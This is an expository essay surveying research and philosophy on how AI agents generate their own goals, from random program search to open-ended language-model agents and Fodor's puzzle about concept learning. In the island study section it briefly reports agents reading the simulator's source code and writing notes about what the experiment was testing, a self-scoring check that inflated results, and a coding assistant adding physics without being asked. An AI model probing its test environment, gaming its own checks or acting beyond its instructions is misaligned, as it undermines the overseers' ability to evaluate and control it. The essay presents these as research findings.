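Suppose an agent draws programs at random, and a program of L bits has probability 2^−L. At a million draws a second, the agent would take on average about one second to find a particular 20-bit program, 13 days to find a 40-bit one, and 36,500 years to find a 60-bit one. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text. Several programs may state the same goal, which improves the odds, but most goals a person would find interesting need far more than eight characters.

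PowerPlay's systematic search has the same difficulty. It builds on a method that is "asymptotically optimal", which means that as problems grow, the method is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor. That factor is 1/P(p), where P(p) is the probability of the best program p. For a 60-bit program, it is about 10¹⁸.

The designer can change these odds without changing what the language can express. Suppose each instruction takes four bits and the program for "build a tower" has 15 instructions, or 60 bits. If the designer adds a four-bit instruction that replaces 11 of those, the program shrinks to five instructions, or 20 bits, and the wait falls from 36,500 years to a second. For an agent with a limited lifetime, leaving out that instruction would have nearly the same effect as forbidding the goal.

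An agent can also shorten the search by finding a long program in parts. If a 60-bit program consists of three 20-bit parts, finding and keeping each part separately takes about three seconds, plus the time to find a short program that joins them. But the agent will keep a part only if it passes the test for new tasks. PowerPlay's test is greedy. Schmidhuber notes that a long run of easy discoveries may keep the system from learning hard tasks, at least for a while, although he expects the easy discoveries to run out before long.

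OMNI-EPIC can write programs much longer than 60 bits because its language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing which programs and tasks tend to occur, so it doesn't treat all strings of the same length as equally likely. This makes many useful goals easier to find, but presumably leaves goals unlike anything people have written very improbable. Faldor and colleagues warn that without good guidance, a search through all possible environments could go on producing trivial, redundant or overly complex tasks forever. Consistent with this, variety dropped when they removed the judgements of interestingness, even though the system could still express all the same tasks. They suggest that a growing archive could lead the model well beyond its human data, but leave this for future research.

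So the generator's bias can limit which goals an agent tries, much as a restricted goal space does, but experience can change a bias. Schmidhuber suggests making programs more likely after they succeed, so that an agent's successes affect what it tries next. By contrast, the block-moving arm's goals never gain a number for height, however often it succeeds. With a complete language, learning could in principle lead the agent to any goal of the right form.

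A fully expressive goal language is an advantage, but it doesn't make an agent the author of its goals. A coin-flipping machine that writes random programs has every computable goal in its goal space, but there is little reason to say it sets its own goals. If Steward is right that all animals act within tight limits, a limited language doesn't show that an agent lacks self-determination either. Two agents could both write their goals in Python, one using a generator that its designers trained and froze, the other using a generator that keeps changing in response to the agent's own successes and failures. Only the second agent would have any part in determining which goals it readily generates.

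## What language-model agents do when given no task

An agent built on a language model can state its goals in English or in program code, so its goal space leaves out very little. Researchers have left such agents alone to see which goals they come up with. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed study so far. It used 13 copies of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7. Each copy controlled a body on a small simulated island for 30 hours. The first message each one received was "Begin".

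### Thirty hours on an island

The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which was called the Spire. The agent received a text description listing the position, size and colour of everything on the island. Its six commands let it walk to a position, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. Throwing the rock hard enough made new cubes appear, but this wasn't in the instructions.

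Every hour, the researchers' software restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation. The agent kept only a folder of files, including one for what it had done and one for what it had learned.

The agents set themselves many challenges. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop around the whole circle without touching the ground. Another set out to put a cube on each of eleven platforms in a single session. A third placed the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop and later rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins.

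One agent also replaced its goal-achievement function, the test it used to score itself. It had written a program for juggling two cubes, which reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had mostly been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record and tried to juggle again under stricter rules.

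The 13 runs began identically and then diverged. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, some as early as hour 2 and one as late as hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never stood on a raised platform. In its notes, it listed as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and advised against wasting time on climbing. It spent most of its run making pictures on the ground and made a new one in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it checked which shapes it had already made and chose one that was missing.

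The differences presumably began with chance variation in the model's output and grew because each agent reread its own notes every hour. Agent 12 could still have written "climb the Spire" as a goal, but the false belief in its notes made that very unlikely and so narrowed the range of goals it was likely to set.

### Judging whether the agents played

Cloos and colleagues drew on theories of human and animal play to propose four signatures:

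- The agent invents unnecessary rules and challenges.
- It returns to old activities and varies them.
- It treats objects as something else, as when one agent stood in for the hour hand of a clock made of cubes.
- It pursues goals for their own sake and holds them lightly, so it may change or drop them.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the runs to compare the models. It read the records of three runs at a time, one each from Opus 4.7 and two less capable Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with the model names removed. It identified episodes and scored each from 0 to 100 on every signature, using descriptions of human play as reference points. For invented rules, moving a ball towards a target scores 0, and requiring the ball to bounce exactly three times first scores 50. Episodes counted only if something happened on the island beyond talk. Over the first ten hours, Opus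 4.7's total on each signature was about five times Haiku 4.5's.

These totals add up the scores for all episodes, so an agent can raise its total by doing more things, even if none of them is more playful. The scale for the fourth signature also gives 50 to someone who decides to build a tower and adjusts the design when it wobbles. Adjusting the design is evidence of flexibility, but it doesn't show that the builder wanted the tower for its own sake. Cloos and colleagues describe their account as behavioural and leave open whether the agents experience anything like fun.

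### What the agents learned

The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything in the 30 hours. They gave those 13 agents and 13 others with blank memory files one hour to work on each of four goals.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the highest number was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the highest number was 6 |
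| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The model was the same in both groups, so any advantage had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers deleted entries from three agents' files and ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, and two is the most that the twelve original cubes allow. Its other scores did not change. Another agent's notes included a false claim that it couldn't reliably stack cubes by placing them, and deleting this claim improved its score for the tallest tower.

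The third agent had learned that it could throw a cube much higher in mid-jump. Without that entry, it took 19 minutes rather than 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire. The researchers hadn't known this was possible. An AI coding assistant had written the relevant physics into the simulator without being asked to.

This is good evidence that activity without an assigned task can produce useful knowledge, although the deletions involved only three selected agents. It is weaker evidence of how the agents form goals, because the researchers set all four goals in the tests.

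### The designers' influence

The agents had no assigned task but received a good deal of direction. A file called SOUL.md described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. According to one of the paper's captions, the researchers ask the agent "to be curious and to explore".

The model also often signalled that it had finished, and each time it received an automatic message to keep going and do whatever it wanted. Some agents occasionally replied with only a full stop. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly resets. Without these messages and resets, the agents would probably have done far less.

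The island and the files made some goals more likely than others. The six commands suit stacking, arranging and throwing, and a ring can easily serve as a hoop. The researchers instructed the agent to note in its knowledge file what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which may have encouraged it to run experiments. They also ruled out some goals by strictly isolating the agents. In early runs without this isolation, they saw agents read the island's source code, interact with parallel runs and write notes about what the experiment was testing.

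To see how much SOUL.md mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, though they measured that range with a fixed list, which limited how much variety they could detect. They also kept the resets, the automatic messages and the instructions in the memory files. Even so, the description of the agent as curious was probably not the main source of the variety.

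The choice of model seems to have mattered more. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt and SOUL.md, but took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in a different coding assistant, which may explain part of the difference.

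### Asking the agent for a goal

The island agents never received an instruction to come up with tasks. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, made this an explicit step. They used Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, and gave it tools for listing, reading and writing files. When the user provides no task, the agent works like this:

1. A system message tells the model to write a task, taking its long-term memory into account.
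2. The model plans, writes code, runs it and looks at the result, repeating this until it has finished the task.
3. It saves a summary to a file that it can read in later runs.

Unlike Absolute Zero, the model doesn't train on the tasks it writes. Given no task, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for checking square and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that exercises like these are common in the human-written text that language models learn from.

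The tasks the agent set itself depended heavily on the prompt. It explored its files only if the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. The tasks also depended on what the agent saved. If it didn't record that it had done a task, it often set itself the same one again. The tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to save each task together with what it did and what happened. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

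These are qualitative observations of one small model, so they don't show that asking an agent for goals leads to duller goals than leaving it on an island. In both studies, though, the agent's record of its past strongly affected what it did next. For example, Agent 12 kept finding new shapes because it had a list of earlier ones.

### Whether the goals converge

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) found strong behavioural tendencies within individual models. Szeider ran six models three times each, told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted, and gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator. In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on projects. One o3 agent, for example, designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning signals, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In all three runs with Claude Opus 4.1,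 the agent explored philosophical questions about its own nature. In other runs, agents experimented on their own behaviour, such as by trying to predict their next action. Only Grok 4, from xAI, showed all three kinds of behaviour.

Szeider set the models to produce little or no random variation, which probably made each model's runs more alike. His prompt also told the agents that they "exist in cycles" and write private notes to themselves, and they had little to work with besides ideas. Such an agent may be more likely to write about itself than one with cubes to stack. A later Opus model on the island mostly built, climbed and threw things, which suggests that the surroundings matter, although the change of model could also explain it.

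Many models do very little when left to choose what to do. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models, several of them small, in simulated public-service offices with records to read and decisions to make. Of 1,800 runs with prompts such as "Do what you want", only 18.7% produced a file or a task the agent had chosen for itself. The figure was 16.0% in a nearly empty workspace, so having real work available made no clear difference. Most agents read the records, often repeatedly, and wrote nothing. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to ask anyone for one.

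Results varied more between models than between prompts. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in any of its open-ended runs, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its own. More than half of Apertus's runs yielded only boilerplate, such as generic template files, so an agent that is often active is not necessarily forming interesting goals.

Many models seem to share some preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model generate questions that would lead to similar writing. When 20 models chose between these generated questions and real ones from Quora, nearly all of them preferred the generated questions, often by a wide margin. Style may partly explain this, since the models also preferred well-written questions in general.

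Conversations between models can converge too. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Anthropic found that two copies of Claude 4 given a minimal, open-ended instruction tended to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar endings for four models from different developers. When the conversations are mapped by meaning, each model's tend to end in their own region, with some overlap between models. Although a topic of conversation is not a goal, these conversations show the same mix of shared themes and individual habits.

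Agents can also become more distinct from one another over time. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents over several months and found that the text they wrote without an incoming message became easier to tell apart, while their chat messages remained much alike. Early on, however, the agents rarely started anything themselves.

### What observation can establish

Molinaro and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do when it has full autonomy. Watching agents without tasks gives evidence about these tendencies. Researchers can see whether an agent adopts a goal nobody stated, such as hopping around a circle of cubes, and can compare runs to see how the agent's choice of goal depends on the model, the prompt and the agent's notes.

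The 13 runs are weak evidence of what an agent would never choose. A goal that turns up in one run in ten has about a one in four chance of being absent from all 13. The transcripts also don't show how the model arrived at a goal, and Cloos and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

We also can't tell from observation whether these are final goals. Bowling served no assigned task, but it was a way of complying with the message to continue. The same doubt applies to agents that choose goals based on learning progress.

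Experiments in more varied environments could narrow some of these gaps. Cloos and colleagues changed the model and the prompt but used only one island. Observing what agents do on an island without the ring or cubes would help show how much those objects had suggested the goals of playing basketball and building towers.

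## Combining, exploring and changing a goal space

One of the island agents combined familiar things in an unusual way by rolling the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. Agent 12 kept looking for shapes it had not yet made on the ground. The block-moving arm would need a different way of describing goals to aim for a tower. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes three kinds of creativity that fit these cases fairly well.

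### Boden's three kinds of creativity

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The combination has to have some point, so combining ideas at random is rarely enough.

*Exploratory* creativity is finding something new within a *conceptual space*, a structured style of thought such as a school of painting or a theory in chemistry. Boden compares it to turning off a motorway onto a small road that was already on the map.

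*Transformational* creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible within the old one.

Suppose the arm has practised the arrangements (2, 3, 5, 5, 9, 1) and (7, 7, 1, 1, 4, 8). It could combine them by taking the red block's target from the first and the other two blocks' targets from the second, which gives (2, 3, 1, 1, 4, 8). This combination is one of the 970,200 arrangements in the goal space, so the arm could also have found it by exploring. The arm could also try to combine the two goals as "make one arrangement, then the other". Six numbers can't represent that goal, so the goal space would have to change.

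Trying a diagonal line after making only rows would be plain exploration. Describing each block by column, row and height would be transformation. If blocks stack squarely, adding height allows 59,400 more arrangements with a stack of two and 600 more with a stack of three. This increases the number of stable arrangements by only 6%, but it lets the arm aim for towers.

Boden thinks changes to a space vary in degree, from small ones, like adding roof extensions in a village, to large ones, like re-routing the motorway. She also thinks programs can transform their spaces fairly easily, but that it is hard to state our values clearly enough for a program to judge the results. For example, a program could easily give the arm a new number for the sum of the three columns, or for the red block's distance from the lamp. Most of these additions would be useless, so the arm would need some way to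 identify the useful ones.

### Rules for the space and rules for searching it

Boden doesn't say exactly what fixes the edge of a conceptual space. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, makes her account more precise with a universe of possibilities and three sets of rules:

- U is the universe of all possible concepts.
- R is the set of rules that decides which members of U belong to the conceptual space C.
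- T is the set of rules by which a particular creator gets from some concepts to others.
- E is the set of rules that judges how valuable a concept is.

Writing [R] for the function that picks out the concepts R allows, the space is

C = [R](U).

The creator starts from an empty concept and applies T repeatedly. Its successes are the concepts it reaches that E approves.

If the concepts are goals, C is the goal space, and what T can reach corresponds roughly to the support. For the arm, R is the designer's definition of a goal.

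Separating R from T shows a kind of change that Boden did not describe. Suppose the arm's sampling rule always leaves the red block at (1, 1), so the arm can reach only 9,702 arrangements. A new sampling rule that moves the red block would let the arm reach the other 960,498, which were already in the goal space. Wiggins calls this a *T-transformation*, and a change to the rules of the space an *R-transformation*. To illustrate a difference in T, he compares an expert organist with a beginner. Both follow the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, but only the expert can harmonise a melody at sight.

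He also questions Boden's view that transformation is the deeper kind of creativity. A change to R might add only one dull concept, while a search within a huge existing space might find something hardly anyone else could have found.

*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) similarly distinguishes searches limited by hard constraints from searches limited by their own biases. The arm's missing height is a hard constraint. An agent with an expressively complete language would gain almost nothing by changing R, and can bring more goals within reach only by changing T.

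Wiggins's framework also covers accidents in which the creator produces something outside its own space. He calls these *aberrations* and suggests using the valuable ones as training examples for a revised R. The nearest equivalent for the arm is an outcome that its goals can't describe, such as one block landing on top of another. To learn from this accident, the arm needs an E that can assign value to something R excludes. Wiggins argues for this reason that E must be independent of R.

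Learning progress fails this test because the arm's goal format can't represent a tower. Without that goal, the arm has no success rate for towers and so no progress to measure. An arm rewarded for finding unusual camera images could detect that the stack was unusual, but it would still need a way to change its goal format.

### Transformation as exploration one level up

Wiggins's main result is that transformation is itself a kind of exploration. The argument has four steps:

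1. Write R and T in some language, so that each set of rules is a string of symbols.
2. All the possible strings now form a space of their own.
3. A creator can search this higher space using higher-level rules, which determine which strings are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which are valuable.
4. A change of rules is valuable if it lets the creator reach at least one new concept that the original E approves.

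Chemists used to think of carbon atoms as forming chains, until Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. His proposal changed R, but chemists could still judge it by the old standard of how well it explained their data.

The arm could search a list of goal formats in the same way, trying "column and row", then "column, row and angle", then "column, row and height". It would still be choosing from a list, and whoever wrote the list would have determined which formats it could find. A further level could search for ways to write such lists. Wiggins asks what higher levels would mean but leaves the question open.

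The distinction between exploration and transformation still holds after this result, but only relative to a level. Once R is fixed, a goal is either in the space or outside it. To aim for a tower, the arm would also need to be able to edit its own goal format. Wiggins goes further and argues that a transformational creator must be in some sense aware of its rules. The distinction is not absolute, because anyone who counts the whole of U as the space can describe every change as exploration. Wiggins himself calls the boundary in Boden's account "ill-defined".

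*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022), a survey, seems to contradict Wiggins by holding that transformation does not discover new concepts through exploration. In its example, an agent in a grid world needs to keep a switch pressed. The agent redescribes its actions in terms of the forces they apply, and then finds that a box pushed onto the switch will hold it down. But the survey also says that finding the right redescription is challenging, and Wiggins treats that step as a search. The two accounts are compatible if the survey is describing how a transformation is applied and Wiggins is describing how it is found.

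What counts as transformation also depends on how we define the space. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) translates the framework into the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning in several ways. If the concepts are states of the world, the agent can't transform the space, because it can't change which states exist. The agent can transform the space if it is the agent's own model of those states.

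In another of their translations, the space contains every sequence of events that the agent's policy makes sufficiently likely. If the threshold is 1%, an arm that raises its chance of producing some sequence from 0.5% to 5% just by practising has changed its space. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) also defines transformation broadly, counting any change of hypothesis in response to growing experience. Such definitions make transformation easier to identify formally, but they don't separate inventing goals from getting better at old ones.

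### Models and meta-models

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, classify novelty in much the same way. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) judge novelty against a *model*, which describes the system, and a *meta-model*, which supplies the concepts for building such models. They compare the meta-model to the key of a map. Taylor (2018) adopts their three types of novelty under new names in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*.

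| Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | What has to change | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Exploratory | Nothing; existing variables take new values | The red block's target moves from column 4 to column 5 |
| Innovation | Expansive | The model | Each block gets a number for height |
| Emergence | Transformational | The meta-model | A tower becomes an object in its own right, which the arm can aim to move or combine with other towers |

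Banzhaf and colleagues give adding a third dimension, z, to x and y as an example of innovation, the middle type in their classification. Giving the arm height changes the dimensions of its space, so it looks like transformation in Boden's sense. Whether it counts as innovation for Banzhaf and colleagues depends on the meta-model. It does if the meta-model includes the general concept of a coordinate, because height is then one more coordinate. If the meta-model includes only places on a flat surface, height is a new concept and counts as emergence.

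Taylor's terms match Boden's exploratory, combinational and transformational creativity less closely than he says, because his exploratory novelty includes recombining existing parts, which Boden would call combinational.

Banzhaf and colleagues compare each novelty with the current model and meta-model, so the first tower to become an object in its own right counts as emergence and later ones count as innovation at most. Taylor instead compares every novelty with the initial model, so later cases count as transformational too. He does this because each case, not just the first, can open up further possibilities.

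They also disagree about what makes a system open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues require it to keep producing innovation or emergence, because any changing system normally produces variation. Taylor also counts exploration, since a fixed space may be far too large for a system to exhaust. The arm would exhaust its space in about 22 months at one new arrangement a minute. At the same rate, XLand's 10¹⁸ goals would last more than a hundred times the present age of the universe.

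### Endless goals of the same kind

Even an infinite goal space may offer little worth learning. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended if, at every moment, it will later produce something that an observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, so a finite goal space can't be open-ended in this strict sense. The researchers give two simple examples of open-ended processes.

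In one example, the agent's goals are to count to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Every goal is new, but once the agent knows how to add one, later goals take longer without requiring any new skill.

In the other, a robot sets itself ever higher target speeds that approach its maximum. If the maximum is 2 metres per second, it could aim for 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The twelfth target is only half a millimetre per second faster than the eleventh. The robot never runs out of goals, but they soon become almost identical.

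Both examples are *first-order* problems, where all the goals come from one space. In a *second-order* problem, one open-ended process keeps generating new goal spaces and another generates goals within each. Sigaud and colleagues took this idea from work on meta-diversity search, in which a system called HOLMES adds new goal spaces as it finds new patterns.

Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that second-order problems can be trivial too. A robot could set speed targets for a one-metre walk, then a two-metre walk, then a three-metre walk. Each distance gives it a new space with infinitely many goals, and none of them is interesting. They suggest either having a more demanding observer or requiring the spaces to become more interesting. Either way, someone has to say what makes a goal interesting, which is the difficulty Boden raised about values.

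Whether a problem is first-order or second-order can also depend on how the designer sets up the goals. All the speed and distance targets form a single space in which each goal is a pair of numbers. The problem is first-order if the designer starts with that space and second-order if the designer adds distances one at a time, although the robot may practise exactly the same goals in both cases. The difference matters more when the agent has to work out the new space from its own experience.

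### Classifying goal-setting systems

The table sorts the systems described so far by what they mainly do.

| System | Source of new goals | Main kind of novelty | Reason to classify it differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poppy, CURIOUS, GoalGAN and MAGELLAN | Choosing within a space the researchers defined | Exploration | None that is strong |
| RIG and Skew-Fit | Drawing codes for images | Exploration | Retraining changes which scenes the codes stand for |
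| DIAYN | Learning a skill for each label | Exploration | The labels mean nothing before training, so the agent arguably builds the space |
| IMAGINE | Swapping words between sentences | Combination | The results lie outside the set of sentences it has heard |
| Davidson and colleagues' game generator | Changing and mixing parts of programs | Combination | Every game was already expressible in the researchers' language |
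| Absolute Zero | Writing programs and inputs for three kinds of problem | Exploration | New programs can combine familiar operations |
| PowerPlay | Searching for tasks and solvers together | Exploration | If past successes alter the search, this is a T-transformation |
| OMNI-EPIC | Writing tasks as Python code | Combination and exploration | It adds types of object that its starting tasks lacked |
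| HOLMES | Splitting one goal space into several | Change of space | Engineers fixed the rule for splitting |

OMNI-EPIC is the hardest to classify. Its first moving platform did not fit any model based on its starting tasks alone, so the platform is expansive novelty in Taylor's terms. But if the model is everything Python can express, the platform was always in the space. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who calls OMNI-EPIC's goals new should say which model they are using.

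HOLMES is the strongest candidate for a system that changes its own goal space. By Taylor's standard, the change is probably expansive rather than transformational, since each new space comes from the same kind of autoencoder. On Wiggins's account, HOLMES would be exploring a higher space whose rules it can't change.

### Can language models change the space?

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) comes close to putting Wiggins's higher-level search into practice with a language model. The model starts with a problem P, requirements H that it must respect, and assumptions R that it may change. It first proposes new assumptions R′, then looks for a solution s that fits them:

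p(R′ | P, H, R) × p(s | P, H, R′).

The first factor is the probability of proposing R′, and the second is the probability of finding s under the new assumptions. Suppose the task is to fit three blocks onto two squares. The model might identify its assumption that every block must touch the table, drop it and stack two of the blocks. The method keeps a new set of assumptions only if it preserves the original task and its core difficulty and allows a meaningfully different range of solutions. Since the task stays fixed, the model changes how it pursues its final goal but not the goal itself.

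*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) argues that agents built on language models can combine and explore but do not reach transformational creativity. Such an agent samples its actions from a probabilistic model of human language, and any new tool it writes comes from the same model. The paper considers GPT-5.2's derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics to go beyond known examples without changing the dimensions of the field.

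Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, so it doesn't establish a firm limit. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, which suggests a bias in T more than a gap in R. They also hold that these agents remain subject to human limits, but people do sometimes transform conceptual spaces. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) takes the opposite view, that AI can model all three kinds of creativity.

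There is little evidence to settle this. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes transformational creativity as understudied. Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss one kind of test, in which a system learns from examples in n dimensions and then has to deal with a space of n + 1 dimensions. For example, researchers could train the arm on flat arrangements and check whether it ever aims for a tower. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that researchers could apply such tests systematically across the many uses of AI, because devising each larger space is itself a highly creative task. The test would also have to leave the third dimension for the arm to discover. If the researchers added height to the goal format, a tower would show only that the arm can explore a space they had already enlarged.

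## Whether any goal can be new: Fodor's puzzle about concept learning

The block-moving arm can't aim for a tower until its goals include a number for height. If the designer adds that number, the designer invented the goal. If the arm finds it by searching through possible goal formats, then towers were among the goals it could find from the start. Either way, the arm seems never to come up with anything that wasn't already available. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar view of how people get their concepts for more than thirty years, and concluded that nobody has ever learned a new one.

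### Fodor's argument

Fodor first set out the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inner language, with basic symbols and rules for combining them, and asked how anyone could learn a concept in it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe the kind of experiment that fits his account. A participant sees various shapes, hears that some are "daxes", and has to work out what a dax is. She might guess that daxes are the small ones, then see a large red dax and change her guess to "small or red". The argument runs roughly like this:

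1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the same content as the concept she is learning.
4. So she could already express that content before she learned the concept.
5. So learning never increases what she can express.

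The participant already had SMALL, RED and OR, and found out only which combination of them "dax" stands for. Fodor called this fixing a belief. Other concepts are *primitive*: they aren't built from simpler ones. Nobody could learn a primitive concept by testing hypotheses, because stating the right hypothesis would require the missing concept. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language, where no program written in Python can expand what Python can express.

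In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all concepts expressed by a single word are primitive, since attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms had failed. This led him to conclude that concepts such as CARBURETOR are innate. Much of the debate was about this extra claim, which he later decided he didn't need. He presented a revised argument at a 2005 symposium, whose transcript appears in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, and developed it in *LOT 2* (2008). He argued that to confirm that BACHELOR means "unmarried man", a learner has to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept BACHELOR, whether or not she knows the word. He concluded that even concepts with definitions can't be learned.

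Fodor thought people could acquire concepts without learning them, so he did not infer that all concepts are innate. A blow to the head, for example, might in principle give someone a new concept. In *LOT 2* he suggested that people first learn a stereotype, and that a purely biological process in the brain then produces the concept.

### The same argument for goals

A version for artificial agents needs fewer assumptions:

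1. To adopt a goal, an agent needs a description of the target and a function that scores its progress.
2. It can form these only from the elements and rules of its current representation.
3. So every goal it adopts is one that its representation already allowed.
4. So adopting goals never adds anything to the goal space.

This holds even for an agent that picks goals at random and tests no hypotheses. But it covers only how the agent adopts goals. Some other process might change the representation, as when HOLMES adds a new autoencoder. A defender of the argument can answer that this process also follows rules, which determine the representations it can produce. Every goal the agent adopts would then have been available from the beginning, at least in the sense that the agent's rules could lead to it. Most replies to Fodor depend on whether being available in that sense is the same as already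 having the concept.

### Learning without having the answer first

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, argue that learning a concept by testing hypotheses need not be circular. Their example is a dancer learning Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance of eight moves. She watches the class, forms a partial description and corrects it over several viewings, until she realises that she has left out a move just before the last turn. Now sure of the whole sequence, she puts the full description together for the first time. She had all her evidence before she had the concept, so she didn't need the concept to gather it.

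If the dancer formed the full description while still unsure it was right, and kept checking it, she would have the concept before she finished learning it. Margolis and Laurence see no problem with this, because learning can be an extended event that includes both getting the concept and confirming it.

They also deny that learning has to involve hypotheses. Someone who knows what black things and swans are, and then sees a black swan, acquires the concept BLACK SWAN without forming a hypothesis. This counts as learning, unlike acquiring a concept through a lucky blow to the head, because perception has the function of picking up such information.

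These examples combine concepts that the learner already has. To explain how primitive concepts are learned, Margolis and Laurence use Fodor's own theory of meaning. According to that theory, the concept ZEBRA refers to zebras because zebras reliably activate it. A person who meets her first zebra records how it looks, links that record to a new mental symbol, and assumes that zebras share some hidden nature. If she learned that an animal lacked that nature, she would stop calling it a zebra, however much it looked like one. Her concept is therefore not just a combination of "striped" and "horse-shaped". If she had met a giraffe instead, the same process would have given her a concept of giraffes.

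Fodor objected that such a person learns a theory about zebras and merely acquires the concept as a result. He pointed out that the ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing they were holes in the heavens. Margolis and Laurence reply that a few cases in which a bad theory happens to pick out the right thing don't show that ordinary cases aren't learning. This seems right, but it settles only whether the process counts as learning. The new concept may still have been available already, since the mechanism for forming animal concepts existed beforehand.

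Skill learning in DIAYN resembles this account in one respect, because a label can come to stand for a backflip without the agent building that skill from simpler goals.

Another reply, from Deigan (2023) in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, is that a learner who samples hypotheses at random can test one without having had the ability to think of it. Similarly, someone might open a combination lock by chance without being able to open it at will. An agent that writes random programs might produce one for "build a tower" today and not produce it again for years. It can return to that goal at will only once it stores the program. This reply suits the many goal-setting agents that sample at random, but it doesn't help with PowerPlay's systematic search, which tries candidate programs in a fixed order.

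### Bootstrapping and the charge of circularity

The psychologist Susan Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, rejects Fodor's conclusion. She argues that children sometimes develop systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started with, through a process she calls *Quinian bootstrapping*.

Her main example is number. Young children can mentally represent small sets of objects. They also memorise the list "one, two, three, four" as placeholders, before the words mean much to them. A child matches the first few words to small sets, notices that each next word goes with one more object, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. The child can then think about exactly seven things, which she could not do with either her early grasp of small sets or the memorised list alone.

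The charge of circularity is that the child must be able to represent "each next word means one more" before she can adopt it. The philosopher Georges Rey therefore argues that she could already express the natural numbers. In his terms, bootstrapping adds to her "functioning psychological expressive power" but not to her "semantic expressive power". The philosopher Jacob Beck takes the charge seriously but thinks that constraints on how the mind computes might lead the child to the right meaning without her representing it first. Rule and Piantadosi note that Carey doesn't specify which analogies a child could draw. Until someone specifies them, it's hard to tell whether the number concepts were among the options from the start.

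According to Rule and Piantadosi, Carey answers that Rey's way of talking is "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody denies that people have the potential to develop the concepts they do develop. Carey (2014) also points out that some concepts take years of concentrated study, and that many people never grasp them despite years of teaching at school. Saying that everyone possessed these concepts all along doesn't explain why some people can use them and others can't.

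IMAGINE's plant-growing goals were also partly placeholders until the agent learned through practice to bring water. But its network for checking success could already score them, so Rey's description of the agent as coming to use goals it could already express fits well. Carey can fairly reply that the agent's behaviour changed because it came to use them.

### Latent and explicit hypotheses

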